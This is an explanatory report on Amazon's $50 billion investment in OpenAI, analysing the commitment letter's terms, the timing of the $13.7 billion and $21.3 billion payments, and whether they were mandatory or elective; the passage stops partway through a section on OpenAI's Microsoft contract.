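# Amazon's early payment of the remaining $35 billion of its OpenAI investment

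## The February 2026 deal and how the $50 billion was paid

On February 27, 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. It promised $15 billion within weeks and the other $35 billion once OpenAI either listed its shares on a stock market or reached milestones that the companies have not disclosed, though Amazon could pay sooner. By July 31 it had paid the full $50 billion. OpenAI had not listed its shares, and Amazon gave no public reason for the timing. Outsiders do not know whether Amazon had to pay because OpenAI reached a milestone or chose to pay early, and if it chose to, why it did so when it might have kept the money for two more years. Another question is how long $35 billion will last OpenAI, given how much it spends on computing.

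### The two companies and the need for capital

OpenAI trains large AI models and sells access to individuals by subscription and to businesses that build the models into their own products. On the day of the deal, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and about 50 million paying subscribers, according to Malik (2026), a writer and investor. By late July it had close to a billion weekly users, and OpenAI had expected to reach a billion seven months earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*.

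A software company with that many customers could usually live on its revenue. An AI developer has more trouble doing so because its largest costs come before its sales. Training a model takes a very large number of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the developer has to reserve the chips, buildings and electricity well before it has anything to sell. After release, every answer to a user takes more computing. By then, the developer and its competitors are already working on their next models.

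Malik says OpenAI's goals for 2030 are $280 billion of revenue and $600 billion of spending on computing. The revenue figure probably covers one year and the spending figure several, so one shouldn't be subtracted from the other. Much of the spending falls due before the revenue arrives, and OpenAI was still losing money in the summer of 2026. A company in that position can borrow only part of what it needs and raises the rest by selling shares.

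Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations over the internet. In the second quarter of 2026, AWS brought in about a fifth of Amazon's $200.6 billion of sales, and its revenue was 37% higher than a year before, according to results published on July 30 (Amazon, 2026). In the third quarter, AWS revenue grew 39.3%, the fastest rate in nearly five years, and reached an annual pace of $184 billion (Amazon, 2026). OpenAI needs money for the computing services that AWS sells, and on the day of the investment it agreed to buy much more of them from Amazon.

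### The funding round

News of the talks came out a month before the deal. On January 29 a person with knowledge of the matter described them to the reporters of Bloomberg's *Amazon in Talks to Invest $50 Billion in OpenAI, Expand Ties* (2026). At that point Amazon was considering as much as $50 billion, up to half of a funding round that might reach $100 billion. (In a funding round, a private company sells new shares to a group of investors.)

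The round that OpenAI announced on February 27 came to $110 billion, at a valuation of $730 billion. Amazon accounted for $50 billion, and the AI chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank accounted for $30 billion each. Bloomberg noted in *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value* that the round was OpenAI's largest to date and that Amazon's investment was by far its largest in any company. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, between 2023 and the end of 2025.

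The $730 billion is a "pre-money" valuation, the value investors put on OpenAI before their investment. Adding the $110 billion gives the "post-money" valuation of $840 billion that Malik uses. Both the $110 billion and the $840 billion include all of Amazon's $50 billion, even though Amazon did not yet have to pay $35 billion of it, nearly a third of the $110 billion.

The round seems to have grown before it closed. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that draws on the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's valuation at about $852 billion at the start of August. If that is the post-money valuation of the same round, and the pre-money valuation stayed at $730 billion, investors put in about $122 billion, some $12 billion more than OpenAI had announced. This is an inference from two press figures. The extra money would have come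 from other investors, since Amazon's part was $50 billion in February and still $50 billion in July.

### What Amazon bought

Amazon made its investment under two agreements. The first was part of the funding round and required Amazon to invest $15 billion on March 31, 2026, subject to certain conditions. The second was a commitment letter for the other $35 billion. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes the letter as "separate from and in addition to" the first agreement. Companies listed in the United States use Form 8-K to tell investors about major events without waiting for their next regular accounts.

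Under both agreements, Amazon was buying OpenAI's Series C preferred stock. Preferred stock gives its holders rights that ordinary, or common, shareholders lack, typically an earlier claim on the money if someone buys the company or it fails. The shares turn into common stock if OpenAI holds an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Amazon expects that it would then have to wait through a customary "lock-up" period before selling, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese technology news service's summary of Amazon's July filing. Amazon therefore cannot readily turn the shares into cash.

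Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter published with some passages blacked out, lists the first purchase as 21,812,252 shares and the later commitment as 50,895,254 shares for $34,999,999,447.98, or about $687.69 each. At that price the first block comes to almost exactly $15 billion, so Amazon paid the same price per share in July as in March. If OpenAI had gone public first, Amazon would have received common stock at the same effective price per share.

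The formal buyer is a subsidiary, Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings LLC, and Amazon guarantees its payments. The commitment to buy any remaining shares would have expired no later than December 31, 2028.

The contract let Amazon split the $35 billion into several payments, though press accounts tend to treat it as one tranche, or installment. OpenAI agreed to sell the shares "in one or more Closings" (a closing is when money and shares change hands), and Amazon could buy any portion of them at any time before a listing.

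### The payments in order

Amazon paid the first $15 billion by the end of March. The contract date was March 31, and Amazon recorded the purchase in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report with unaudited accounts, for the quarter that ended that day. The cash flow statement is consistent with this timing, as a net $15.4 billion left Amazon that quarter under the heading that covers acquisitions and stakes in private companies, up from close to zero a year earlier. Some accounts instead date the payment to the signing in February, including *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks.

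Amazon paid the next $13.7 billion between April 1 and June 30, but has not given the day. Its first-quarter report, released at the end of April, listed a $5 billion purchase of Anthropic shares made after March 31 but no purchase under the OpenAI letter. Amazon would very probably have mentioned the $13.7 billion payment too if it had already made it. May or June is therefore more likely than April, though this inference rests only on the omission.

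Amazon paid the last $21.3 billion in July. It disclosed the payment, made after June 30, in its second-quarter Form 10-Q, which it filed on Friday, July 31, the day after it announced its results. PYMNTS and 钛媒体 take the same amounts from that filing and say only that the last payment came after the quarter ended. According to 张's summary, the Financial Times reported on August 1 that OpenAI had received the final batch of money that week. That would put the payment in the last days of July, though this timing comes from the newspaper's reporting rather than the filing.

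| When Amazon paid | Amount | Total so far | Shares at $687.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 31 | $15.0 billion | $15.0 billion | 21.8 million |
| April 1 to June 30 | $13.7 billion | $28.7 billion | about 19.9 million |
| July 1 to July 31 | $21.3 billion | $50.0 billion | about 31.0 million |

The last two share counts are estimates from rounded dollar amounts.

Amazon had paid 39% of the remaining $35 billion by the end of June and the rest by the time it filed on July 31. It made at least two payments and may have made more, because each amount in the filing is a total for a period and the letter set no limit on the number of closings. *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an August 1 story on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that Amazon had transferred the $35 billion ahead of schedule, which reads as a single payment. Other descriptions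 wrongly place the transfer in August, when the news spread. The mistake is easy to make because Amazon reported the second-quarter money and the July money in the same document.

Amazon bought well under half of the shares by June 30 and the rest in July. Any explanation of why it paid early therefore has to fit a purchase in the second quarter as well as one in July. Ideally, the explanation would also account for the uneven split, on which Amazon has not commented.

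Whether the payment was early depends on what it is measured against. Amazon paid before an OpenAI IPO and 29 months before the commitment was due to lapse. 环球网's *消息称亚马逊已完成对OpenAI的500亿美元注资* (2026), another Chinese summary of the Financial Times story, puts the start of OpenAI's listing process in 2027. But Amazon had said in its February press release that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met", so a payment in July was roughly on time. Oddly, Amazon paid without the one public event that would have obliged it to, and did not say which conditions, if any, OpenAI had met. The technology news site The Information pointed this out on the day of the filing, PYMNTS reports.

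## What the contract required before the $35 billion fell due

Amazon and OpenAI's commitment letter set the number of shares, the price and a final date of December 31, 2028, but no payment schedule. Amazon could buy shares whenever it chose until then. It had to buy them only if OpenAI sent notice that it had reached a redacted milestone or was preparing to list its shares.

Amazon was free to pay the balance even if OpenAI had neither gone public nor hit a milestone, as GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, explained in its account of the February filings. Press accounts often left this out. Shopifreaks, for example, wrote that the balance fell due once OpenAI either went public or hit unnamed milestones, which could lead readers to conclude wrongly that a payment without a listing meant OpenAI must have hit a milestone.

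### The three routes to payment

| Route | Who gives notice | What Amazon buys | When the purchase closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elective purchase | Amazon, whenever it likes before a listing | Any part of the remaining shares, or all of them | Sixth business day after the notice |
| Mandatory Funding Event | OpenAI, within two business days of the event | All the remaining shares, subject to a redacted passage | Five business days after Amazon receives the notice |
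| Public listing | OpenAI, at least six weeks before it expects to list | All the remaining shares | Four weeks after the notice, or five business days after the public registration statement, whichever is later |

To make an elective purchase, Amazon only had to send OpenAI written notice, which could be an email. OpenAI could delay the closing by up to 20 more business days for "reasonable regulatory reasons", but it could not refuse the money just because it preferred to sell the shares later or to someone else.

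The companies count business days from the day after the notice, skipping weekends and any day when banks in New York or San Francisco may close. The Financial Times report that 张 summarised points to a closing between Monday, July 27, and Friday, July 31. If the July payment was elective, Amazon probably gave notice between Friday, July 17 (for a July 27 closing), and Thursday, July 23 (for a July 31 closing), about a week before it published its quarterly results.

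This calculation assumes that OpenAI did not delay the closing and that the companies did not agree on another date, as the letter allowed. If OpenAI used the full delay of 20 business days, Amazon could have given notice on about June 18, which would mean it decided on the last payment before the second quarter ended. If the earlier $13.7 billion purchase was also elective, Amazon sent the notice for it no later than June 22, six business days before the end of June.

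A Mandatory Funding Event would have required Amazon to invest the remaining $35 billion. The summary at the front of Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes the event only as OpenAI "meeting specified milestones." OpenAI had two business days to report the event. If it reported late, Amazon still had to buy the shares, but gained an extra day for each day of delay.

If OpenAI had reached the milestone on Monday, July 20, 2026, it would have had to notify Amazon by Wednesday, July 22. A notice received that day would have made the whole remaining amount due on Wednesday, July 29, the same week the money reportedly arrived. For a closing between July 27 and July 31, Amazon would have received the notice between July 20 and July 24, and OpenAI would have reached the milestone between July 16 and July 24. The elective and mandatory timetables differ by only one business day, so the date of the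 last payment cannot show which one applied.

The amounts are better evidence of which route Amazon used. After a Mandatory Funding Event, Amazon ordinarily had to buy all the remaining shares, while the elective route let it buy only some. In the second quarter it bought $13.7 billion of shares and left $21.3 billion, which fits the elective route. The July payment fits both routes because it covered all the remaining shares. The second-quarter payment may still have been mandatory, however. In Amazon's published copy of the letter, the sentence that obliges it to buy "all of the Remaining Commitment Shares" continues into a redacted passage, which could contain an exception or allow payment in stages.

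A public listing, meaning an IPO or a direct listing in the United States, involved a longer procedure. OpenAI first had to file a registration statement, Form S-1, confidentially with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. The form describes a company's business and finances to prospective shareholders. OpenAI then had to notify Amazon at least six weeks before it reasonably expected to list. The money could not fall due until OpenAI had also filed the statement publicly.

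OpenAI had not listed when Amazon paid, so this example is hypothetical. If OpenAI gives notice on Monday, April 5, 2027, and files its Form S-1 publicly on Wednesday, April 21, Amazon pays on May 3. That is four weeks after the notice, which is later than April 28, five business days after the filing. If OpenAI instead waits until Friday, May 7, to file publicly, Amazon pays on Friday, May 14. Under the six-week rule, OpenAI could not have expected to list before May 17.

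In both versions, Amazon pays before the shares begin trading. Amazon's summary in the Form 8-K instead tied the obligation to OpenAI "consummating" a listing, but Amazon noted in the same filing that the letter takes precedence over the summary. Under the letter, the notice and the public filing determine the payment date. Amazon would have paid after a listing only if something, such as a missing regulatory approval, had delayed the purchase.

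Amazon's payment before an IPO is therefore less striking than many headlines suggested, because the contract would normally have required the money shortly before a listing anyway. But for a planned listing to make the money due by July 31, 2026, OpenAI would have had to file a public registration statement by July 24. Such a filing is hard to reconcile with 环球网's report that OpenAI's listing process would begin in 2027.

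### Conditions at each closing

Even after a notice, each purchase could close only if OpenAI satisfied a list of conditions that day or Amazon waived them. Amazon bought shares under the letter at least twice, so the companies had to go through the list at least twice.

Several of the conditions are common in large private investments. OpenAI had made formal statements about itself in the separate agreement for Amazon's first $15 billion of shares, and those statements had to remain accurate. The ones the contract calls fundamental had to be true "in all material respects". Errors in the others excused Amazon from buying only if they were likely to have a "Material Adverse Effect", roughly serious harm to the business. OpenAI also had to have kept its promises to Amazon under the investment contracts. At each closing, its chief executive or chief financial officer had to sign a certificate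 confirming all this.

Regulators had to have given any approvals the sale required, and there could be no law or court order prohibiting Amazon from buying. OpenAI could not be in bankruptcy or similar proceedings, and it could not have signed a definitive agreement to sell itself.

An agreement to sell OpenAI ended Amazon's obligation to buy its remaining shares, but Amazon could still choose to buy them. To do so, it had to waive the condition and send notice, and the purchase had to close at least two business days before the sale of OpenAI closed. The rule favoured Amazon because it could have bought the shares just before a sale it liked or stayed out of one it disliked.

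Outsiders can read only part of what either company had to do. Amazon redacted a condition headed "Specified Event(s)" and two more headed "Commercial Agreements". The letter also refers to two conditions in the earlier share purchase agreement, which Amazon did not publish with the letter. OpenAI's duty to sell depended on conditions in that agreement too.

An outstanding regulatory approval or a Specified Event delayed a purchase but did not cancel it. The closing moved to five business days after the company cleared the obstacle or Amazon waived the condition, and all other conditions had to be met on the new date. If the law allowed Amazon to buy only some of the shares, it had to buy that many and leave the rest for later.

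An elective purchase is the simpler explanation for the second-quarter payment, but under that last rule a mandatory purchase could also have produced the two uneven payments. If OpenAI had reached its milestone in the second quarter, and the law had then allowed Amazon to buy only $13.7 billion of shares, Amazon would have had to buy those at once and the other $21.3 billion after the restriction ended. There is no sign that this happened, and neither company is known to have reported such a legal limit.

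The section that lists Amazon's conditions lets Amazon waive them, but a general clause near the end of the letter requires written consent from both companies to waive any term. The specific wording probably prevails over the general clause, and the conflict would rarely matter in practice, since OpenAI had little reason to object to a waiver that brought it money. Amazon could overlook an inaccurate statement or an unmet commercial condition, but a waiver could not make a purchase lawful if a court had forbidden it.

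Because Amazon could waive conditions, its payments do not prove that OpenAI met them all. Nor do they prove that a particular obstacle disappeared before Amazon paid. If the obstacle was one of the redacted conditions, Amazon might have been able to pay while it remained.

### The parent company's guarantee

Amazon bought the shares through a subsidiary that may have little money of its own, so OpenAI required the parent company, Amazon.com, Inc., to guarantee every payment. The parent signed the letter only to give that guarantee.

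If the subsidiary had failed to pay, OpenAI could have claimed the money from Amazon without suing the subsidiary first. The guarantee would have survived the subsidiary's bankruptcy, and Amazon gave up nearly every defence that a guarantor can normally raise. Amazon also promised to have enough money available at each closing. OpenAI ran little risk that Amazon would be unable to pay, because Amazon (2026) reported $143.1 billion of cash and marketable securities on March 31, about four times the $35 billion it still had to invest.

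If Amazon had refused to pay when it was obliged to, OpenAI could have asked a Delaware court to order Amazon to complete the purchase. It could also have claimed damages, normally up to the amount Amazon had not yet paid. That cap fell from $35 billion to $21.3 billion after the second-quarter payments. It did not apply to intentional fraud, wilful misconduct or claims under the companies' commercial contracts. GeekWire noted that both companies had given up their right to a jury trial.

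These terms obliged Amazon to pay once the $35 billion fell due. Without a milestone or a listing, OpenAI could have asked Amazon to bring the payment forward to July but could not have compelled it to.

### How the commitment could end

Under the letter, Amazon's obligation would end automatically once it had paid the full amount and received the shares, as happened in July 2026. The obligation could also have ended in three other ways, each of which would have let Amazon keep any money it had not yet invested.

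Amazon's commitment would have expired on December 31, 2028, if neither a milestone nor a listing had required it to pay by then and it had not chosen to pay.

Amazon's commitment to buy would have ended early if a Specified Event began before OpenAI listed its shares and was still unresolved 12 months after the listing. If OpenAI had listed on May 17, 2027, for example, the commitment could have ended on May 17, 2028, more than seven months before the final date. This clause would have protected Amazon from owing money indefinitely to a public company while a continuing problem blocked the purchase.

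A valid termination of the collaboration agreement would also have cancelled any part of the $35 billion that Amazon had not yet paid. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and an OpenAI subsidiary signed that separate contract on the same day. Amazon described its purpose as making services that use OpenAI's models available to Amazon and on AWS. The companies have not published the agreement, so, as GeekWire pointed out, outsiders do not know how either of them could terminate it.

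This link gave Amazon leverage over OpenAI, at least if Amazon had some right to terminate the collaboration agreement. A dispute over their joint products could have cost OpenAI up to $35 billion of new capital. Each payment reduced the amount at risk, and the last one brought it to zero. OpenAI now keeps the money even if the collaboration breaks down, although the commercial contracts may contain other penalties. If Amazon paid by choice, it also chose to give up this leverage, so an explanation of its decision should include a benefit large enough to compensate.

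### What Amazon redacted

Amazon replaced twelve passages of the published letter with asterisks. Three are email addresses, and the other nine concern when Amazon had to pay and what could prevent or delay the payment.

| Redacted material | Number of passages | What readers can still tell |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "Mandatory Funding Event" | 1 | Amazon calls it OpenAI "meeting specified milestones" |
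| End of the sentence that requires a purchase after that event | 1 | It follows the duty to buy all the remaining shares |
| Condition on Specified Events | 1 | An unmet condition postpones the closing |
| Conditions on commercial agreements | 2 | Only the heading is visible |
| Meanings of "Specified Event" and "Specified Event Termination" | 2 | OpenAI has to report both promptly to Amazon |
| Meaning of "Specified Regulatory Approval" | 1 | It concerns approvals needed for a lawful sale of the shares |
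| Meaning of "Material Breach" | 1 | The term appears in none of the operative clauses that readers can see |

The letter required OpenAI to tell Amazon about a Specified Event within two business days of OpenAI's senior managers learning of it, and to do the same for a "Specified Event Termination". It also lets postponed purchases resume after all such terminations, so the term most likely means the end of a Specified Event. GeekWire listed "events that could terminate the $35 billion investment obligation" among the redacted terms, which may reflect a different reading of the phrase. Under the unredacted wording, a Specified Event would normally have delayed Amazon's purchase, and would have ended the obligation only if it lasted for a year after a listing.

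The contract defines "Material Breach", but the term appears in no visible clause apart from its own definition. It must appear in a redacted passage, unless the drafters left the definition in by mistake. The most natural place for it is in the conditions on commercial agreements. If that guess is right, Amazon did not have to buy more shares while OpenAI was in serious breach of one of their business contracts. The term could equally belong to the unfinished sentence about the Mandatory Funding Event.

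Amazon stated at the top of the letter that it had omitted the information because it was "not material" and was of a type that the company treats as private or confidential. The omitted terms could decide when Amazon had to spend $35 billion, nearly a quarter of its cash and marketable securities at the time. But Amazon did disclose the total amount, the existence of the milestones and the final date, so a shareholder could plan for the possibility that it would have to pay the whole sum at short notice without knowing exactly what OpenAI had to achieve first. The omissions matter much more to someone trying to establish why Amazon paid in July.

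Even without redactions, the letter would not include every condition that governed the $35 billion. It relies on several contracts that Amazon did not file with it, including the share purchase agreement, an investment letter, the collaboration agreement and an AWS pricing agreement, and some of the conditions appear only in those contracts.

### What "early" means

The $35 billion had no due date until OpenAI sent a notice, so Amazon's payments were not early. The letter contained no payment schedule, although Darth Sahara reported on iXBT that Amazon had paid ahead of schedule.

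If OpenAI reached the redacted milestone in July and notified Amazon, the last payment was on time. Otherwise, Amazon paid before it had to. It is impossible to know how early, because the obligation might have arisen a few weeks later, in 2027 or not at all. The payment was at most 29 months early, since Amazon made it about five months into the 34 months between the signing of the letter and the final date.

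Measuring from December 31, 2028 can also misrepresent Amazon's alternatives, because the commitment would have expired on that date and no payment was due then. If Amazon had waited, it might have paid later, or not at all if OpenAI had neither reached the milestone nor prepared a listing in time. Amazon gave up that possibility by choosing to buy in 2026.

The February press release suggests that the companies expected from the start that Amazon would pay well before the final date. In it, Amazon promised the $35 billion "in the coming months", which could reasonably mean five months but not almost three years.

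They did not explain the "certain conditions" in the press release. They may have meant the milestone or a listing, in which case they expected one of those events within months. They may instead have meant the closing conditions, such as regulatory approvals and the redacted commercial terms. In that case, Amazon had always intended to buy the shares once those conditions were met, and its payments in the second quarter and July followed the original plan even if OpenAI never reached a milestone.

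The press release is evidence of what the companies expected, but it did not bind them to a date. They labelled their remarks about "planned investments" and "the effect of conditions" as forward-looking statements, a label that warns investors events may turn out differently. The commitment letter lists the documents that make up their full agreement on the investment, and the press release is not among them. OpenAI therefore could not have enforced the words "in the coming months" if Amazon had paid nothing more by the end of 2026.

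## Whether Amazon had to pay or chose to

Press accounts disagree about whether Amazon had to pay. The Financial Times reported on August 1 that it did not. According to 张's summary of that story, Amazon paid even though OpenAI had neither gone public nor made a major breakthrough in AI. A day later, Shopifreaks assumed that Amazon did have to pay, and noted only that Amazon had not said which milestones released the money. The Information took no side and, according to PYMNTS, noted that Amazon had not specified why it paid.

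Amazon probably chose to make both payments, but the evidence is much stronger for the $13.7 billion it paid in the second quarter than for the $21.3 billion it paid in July.

### The case for an obligation

The case that Amazon had to pay is strongest for the July payment alone. Suppose Amazon bought the first $13.7 billion of shares by choice, and OpenAI then reached the redacted milestone in the second half of July. Amazon's commitment letter defines the remaining shares as the full commitment minus the shares Amazon has already bought under it. Amazon would therefore have had to buy about 31.0 million shares for $21.3 billion, which is what it bought.

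This account is consistent with the published text. If it is correct, there is no need to explain why Amazon would pay, and give up its leverage over OpenAI, before it had to.

Amazon's silence is also consistent with OpenAI having reached the milestone. Amazon had treated the milestone as confidential in February, and confirming in July that OpenAI had reached it might have revealed something about OpenAI's technology or finances to competitors.

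The main evidence on the other side is the Financial Times's statement that neither trigger had occurred, and its value depends on how the newspaper knew. The Financial Times gives no source for this statement, though it attributes a different part of the story, about OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, to people familiar with the matter. The reporters may have heard from the same people that neither trigger had occurred, or they may have inferred it because OpenAI had announced no breakthrough. That inference works only if the milestone was a breakthrough.

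### What the milestone may have been

Most published reports point to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The Information reported in February that the conditions for the $35 billion could include an IPO or AGI. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI*, published the day of the deal, cites The Information's sources for a still undefined "AGI milestone". Those sources therefore described the terms no later than the day the companies signed them, and perhaps during negotiations.

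Later accounts stated the terms without hedging. In early May, the financial data company Calcbench wrote in *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) that OpenAI had to achieve AGI, citing the Financial Times, and that without AGI or an IPO, Amazon was committed to only $15 billion. Tom's Hardware had also written that the investment would stay at $15 billion until one of the two happened. Both overlooked Amazon's right to buy sooner, although Calcbench had quoted Amazon's description of that right a few paragraphs earlier. Readers who relied on such accounts would have found the July payment confusing.

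GeekWire treats the AGI theory as speculation by The Verge and others. It counters the theory by quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the business news channel CNBC on the day of the deal, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a signal that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause.

Altman's remark does not establish what the milestone was. He was talking about deals that end when AGI arrives, and GeekWire notes that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft has an AGI clause. An AGI milestone in Amazon's deal would instead require Amazon to invest, and the partnership would continue. If anything, the remark makes such a milestone slightly more plausible, because Amazon would have had little reason to promise $35 billion on the arrival of AGI if it lost access to OpenAI's models the same day. Even if Altman did mean to rule out AGI, the actual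 milestone would still be unknown.

The notice rules contain a better clue. OpenAI had to report the milestone within two business days of reaching it. For a Specified Event, the undisclosed kind of problem that could delay a purchase, the two days started only when OpenAI's senior managers learned of it. The drafters apparently expected OpenAI to know at once when it had reached the milestone, as it would with a signed contract, a product launch or a formal decision. AGI in the everyday sense has no definite date, but a contract could give it one by defining AGI as a test score, a level of profit or the verdict of a panel.

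Amazon's *Form 8-K* refers to "specified milestones," so AGI could be one of several. Amazon did not disclose whether OpenAI had to reach all of them or only one.

The milestones could also be ordinary targets, which a company can reach without outsiders noticing. In its first-quarter report, Amazon disclosed that it would make up to $20 billion available to Anthropic in stages, as Amazon delivered agreed amounts of computing capacity. A similar test for OpenAI might involve Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, since OpenAI had agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity through AWS. This is a guess by analogy, and the contracts differ in at least one way: Amazon has to meet the Anthropic milestones, while OpenAI had to meet those in the commitment letter.

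In February, Amazon promised to invest the money within months if certain conditions were met. If those conditions included the milestone, an ordinary target would also fit that timeline better than AGI, because expecting AGI so soon would have been a bold forecast.

If the milestone was AGI in the everyday sense, Amazon almost certainly paid by choice, because OpenAI would hardly have reached AGI in July without announcing it. If the milestone was a sales or capacity target, the lack of an announcement is very weak evidence that Amazon paid by choice.

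### The case for a choice

The strongest evidence that Amazon chose to pay is that it bought only some of the shares in the second quarter, when the milestone would normally have required it to buy all of them at once. Three accounts of the payments are consistent with the contract.

| What happened | What else would have to be true | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon chose to make both payments | Nothing unusual | The Financial Times reported that neither trigger had occurred |
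| Amazon chose to pay $13.7 billion, and OpenAI then reached the milestone | OpenAI reached it between about July 16 and July 24, if the money arrived in the last week of July | None beyond the timing and amount of the payment |
| OpenAI reached the milestone in the second quarter, and Amazon paid in stages | An exception, a legal limit or an agreement let Amazon delay $21.3 billion | None beyond the redactions |

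The last account is the least likely, although the published text does not exclude it. The redacted part of the clause on mandatory purchases could contain an exception. Amazon summarised that clause in its February Form 8-K and again in its first-quarter report, and both times wrote that it would have to buy all the remaining shares, subject to certain terms and conditions. A right to pay in stages could be one of those terms, but it would be strange to omit it from a description of when $35 billion falls due.

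A legal limit is no more plausible. 张 reports that the full $50 billion gives Amazon a stake of about 5% in OpenAI, which suggests it owned roughly 3% after the second-quarter payment. The law would have had to stop Amazon at about 3% and then allow it 5% within weeks. A missing regulatory approval would more likely have delayed the whole purchase.

Even in that case, the July payment might have been voluntary. Once the law allowed the rest of the purchase, Amazon owed the money only after either Amazon or OpenAI called for it.

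The companies could also have agreed to postpone part of a mandatory purchase, because the letter let them choose another closing date or amend any term in writing. But OpenAI was losing money and had little reason to wait for $21.3 billion. Amazon had plenty of cash and no obvious need for the delay.

None of this does much to show whether Amazon had to make the July payment or chose to, since it could have made the same purchase in the same week either way. The main evidence that it chose to is the Financial Times's reporting.

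Apart from the unattributed statement about the triggers, the newspaper's sources offer some indirect support for the view that Amazon chose to pay. They said that Amazon finally agreed to put in the full amount after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. That sounds like a choice, which Amazon would not have had after receiving a mandatory notice. But the sources may have been speaking loosely, since Amazon had already agreed to the full amount in February. Under the closing conditions, a dispute with Microsoft could also have held up a mandatory purchase.

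Amazon may also have decided in the spring to buy all the shares and split the purchase into two payments. The unequal amounts would then reflect Amazon's cash planning or OpenAI's needs, not a milestone. This is the simplest explanation because it requires only one decision and no event that outsiders missed.

### What Amazon wrote in its quarterly reports

In its first-quarter report, Amazon treated the milestones as future events. It repeated its February summary almost word for word and did not say that OpenAI had met any of them. The report, filed on April 30 according to Calcbench, also mentioned no purchase of OpenAI shares after March. If OpenAI had reached the milestone by April 20, the whole $35 billion would normally have been due by April 29. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have reached it by April 20, unless something delayed the purchase.

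Amazon disclosed the two payments in its second-quarter report. According to 钛媒体's summary, Amazon wrote that it had invested $13.7 billion and later the remaining $21.3 billion. The summary also covers the kind of shares and the restrictions on selling them after an IPO, but mentions no milestone.

The word "invested" does not show whether Amazon had a choice. Amazon had used the same word in its first-quarter report for the initial $15 billion, which the contract required it to pay on March 31, and for $5 billion of Anthropic shares.

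The July payment falls in the third quarter. Amazon's headline results for that quarter were a record operating margin of 13.9% and AWS growth. Amazon has described its OpenAI contract in the notes to its quarterly accounts rather than in its headlines, so any statement about the milestone would more likely be in the notes to the third-quarter Form 10-Q.

Amazon's silence in July is weak evidence for either reading, because companies often report what they bought without explaining why. It counts slightly in favour of an obligation, which Amazon would have had more reason to keep quiet about. Amazon could have disclosed an elective purchase without revealing anything it had redacted, since it had already told shareholders that it could "elect to purchase" the shares. But OpenAI would have had its own reasons to publicise an impressive milestone, particularly with a listing ahead.

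### A choice shortly before an obligation

Amazon could also have paid voluntarily because it knew it would soon have to anyway. Legally, that would be a choice, but not a very significant one.

Under the contract, if OpenAI had told Amazon that it was preparing to list, Amazon could still have sent its own notice and bought the shares before the compulsory date. OpenAI's first filing with the regulator would have been confidential, so outsiders might not have known about it in July.

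The reported timing of the IPO makes this unlikely. In May Calcbench wrote that the listing was supposed to happen later in 2026, but according to 环球网, by August the Financial Times expected the process to begin in 2027. OpenAI could have given more than the minimum notice, but July 2026 would have been very early to give notice of a listing in 2027. GeekWire reported in February that Altman had said only that OpenAI was "open to going public at the right time".

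Outsiders cannot check the milestone in the same way. If OpenAI was four weeks from reaching it in late July, paying early cost Amazon only about $65 million in interest, assuming a rate of 4% a year. If the milestone was years away or out of reach, Amazon gave up much more.

This may explain some of the disagreement in the press. The Financial Times would be right that neither trigger had occurred even if one was only days away.

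### Documents that would settle the question

The best evidence would be the notices that preceded the purchases, because they would show which company started each one. The contract required these notices to be in writing and addressed to the other company's general counsel, with copies to outside law firms, so several people should have them. An email from Amazon choosing to buy the last $21.3 billion of shares would prove that the July purchase was voluntary. The second-quarter payment would have to be checked against its own notice, because Amazon may have chosen to make one payment and been required to make the other.

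The certificates that OpenAI's executives signed at each closing would be less useful, because the contract required them whichever company started the purchase.

An unredacted copy of the letter would show what the milestone was and whether Amazon could pay for a mandatory purchase in stages. That might be enough if the milestone was a public event, such as a product launch. If it was an internal figure, readers would also need OpenAI's records to find out when OpenAI reached it.

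OpenAI's registration statement, once published, could narrow the possibilities. US rules require it to list the company's unregistered share sales from the previous three years, with dates and amounts, so a filing in 2027 should cover every purchase Amazon made under the letter. Several irregular purchases in June and July would be hard to reconcile with a duty to buy everything at once. A single purchase of $21.3 billion in late July would leave open whether Amazon had to make that payment or chose to.

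## The view that a new Microsoft contract cleared the way

People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to put in the full $50 billion only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April 2026. According to 张's summary of the story, the old contract had given Microsoft near-exclusive control over OpenAI's cloud services, and Microsoft had considered legal action over Amazon's deal.

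The dates support this view, and it may well explain why Amazon waited until the spring to buy any of the extra shares. But the April contract did not require Amazon to buy anything, so it cannot fully explain why Amazon had paid everything by the end of July.

### What Microsoft controlled after October 2025

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion at the beginning of 2023, according to the Reuters story *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (Tanna, 2026). Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI ran its models on Azure, Microsoft's competitor to AWS, and companies that wanted to rent those models from a large cloud provider had to use Azure.

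The two companies loosened these terms in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company. Microsoft received a 27% stake and 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it supply any new computing capacity before OpenAI could turn to a competitor. GeekWire noted that OpenAI also became free to develop products with other companies.

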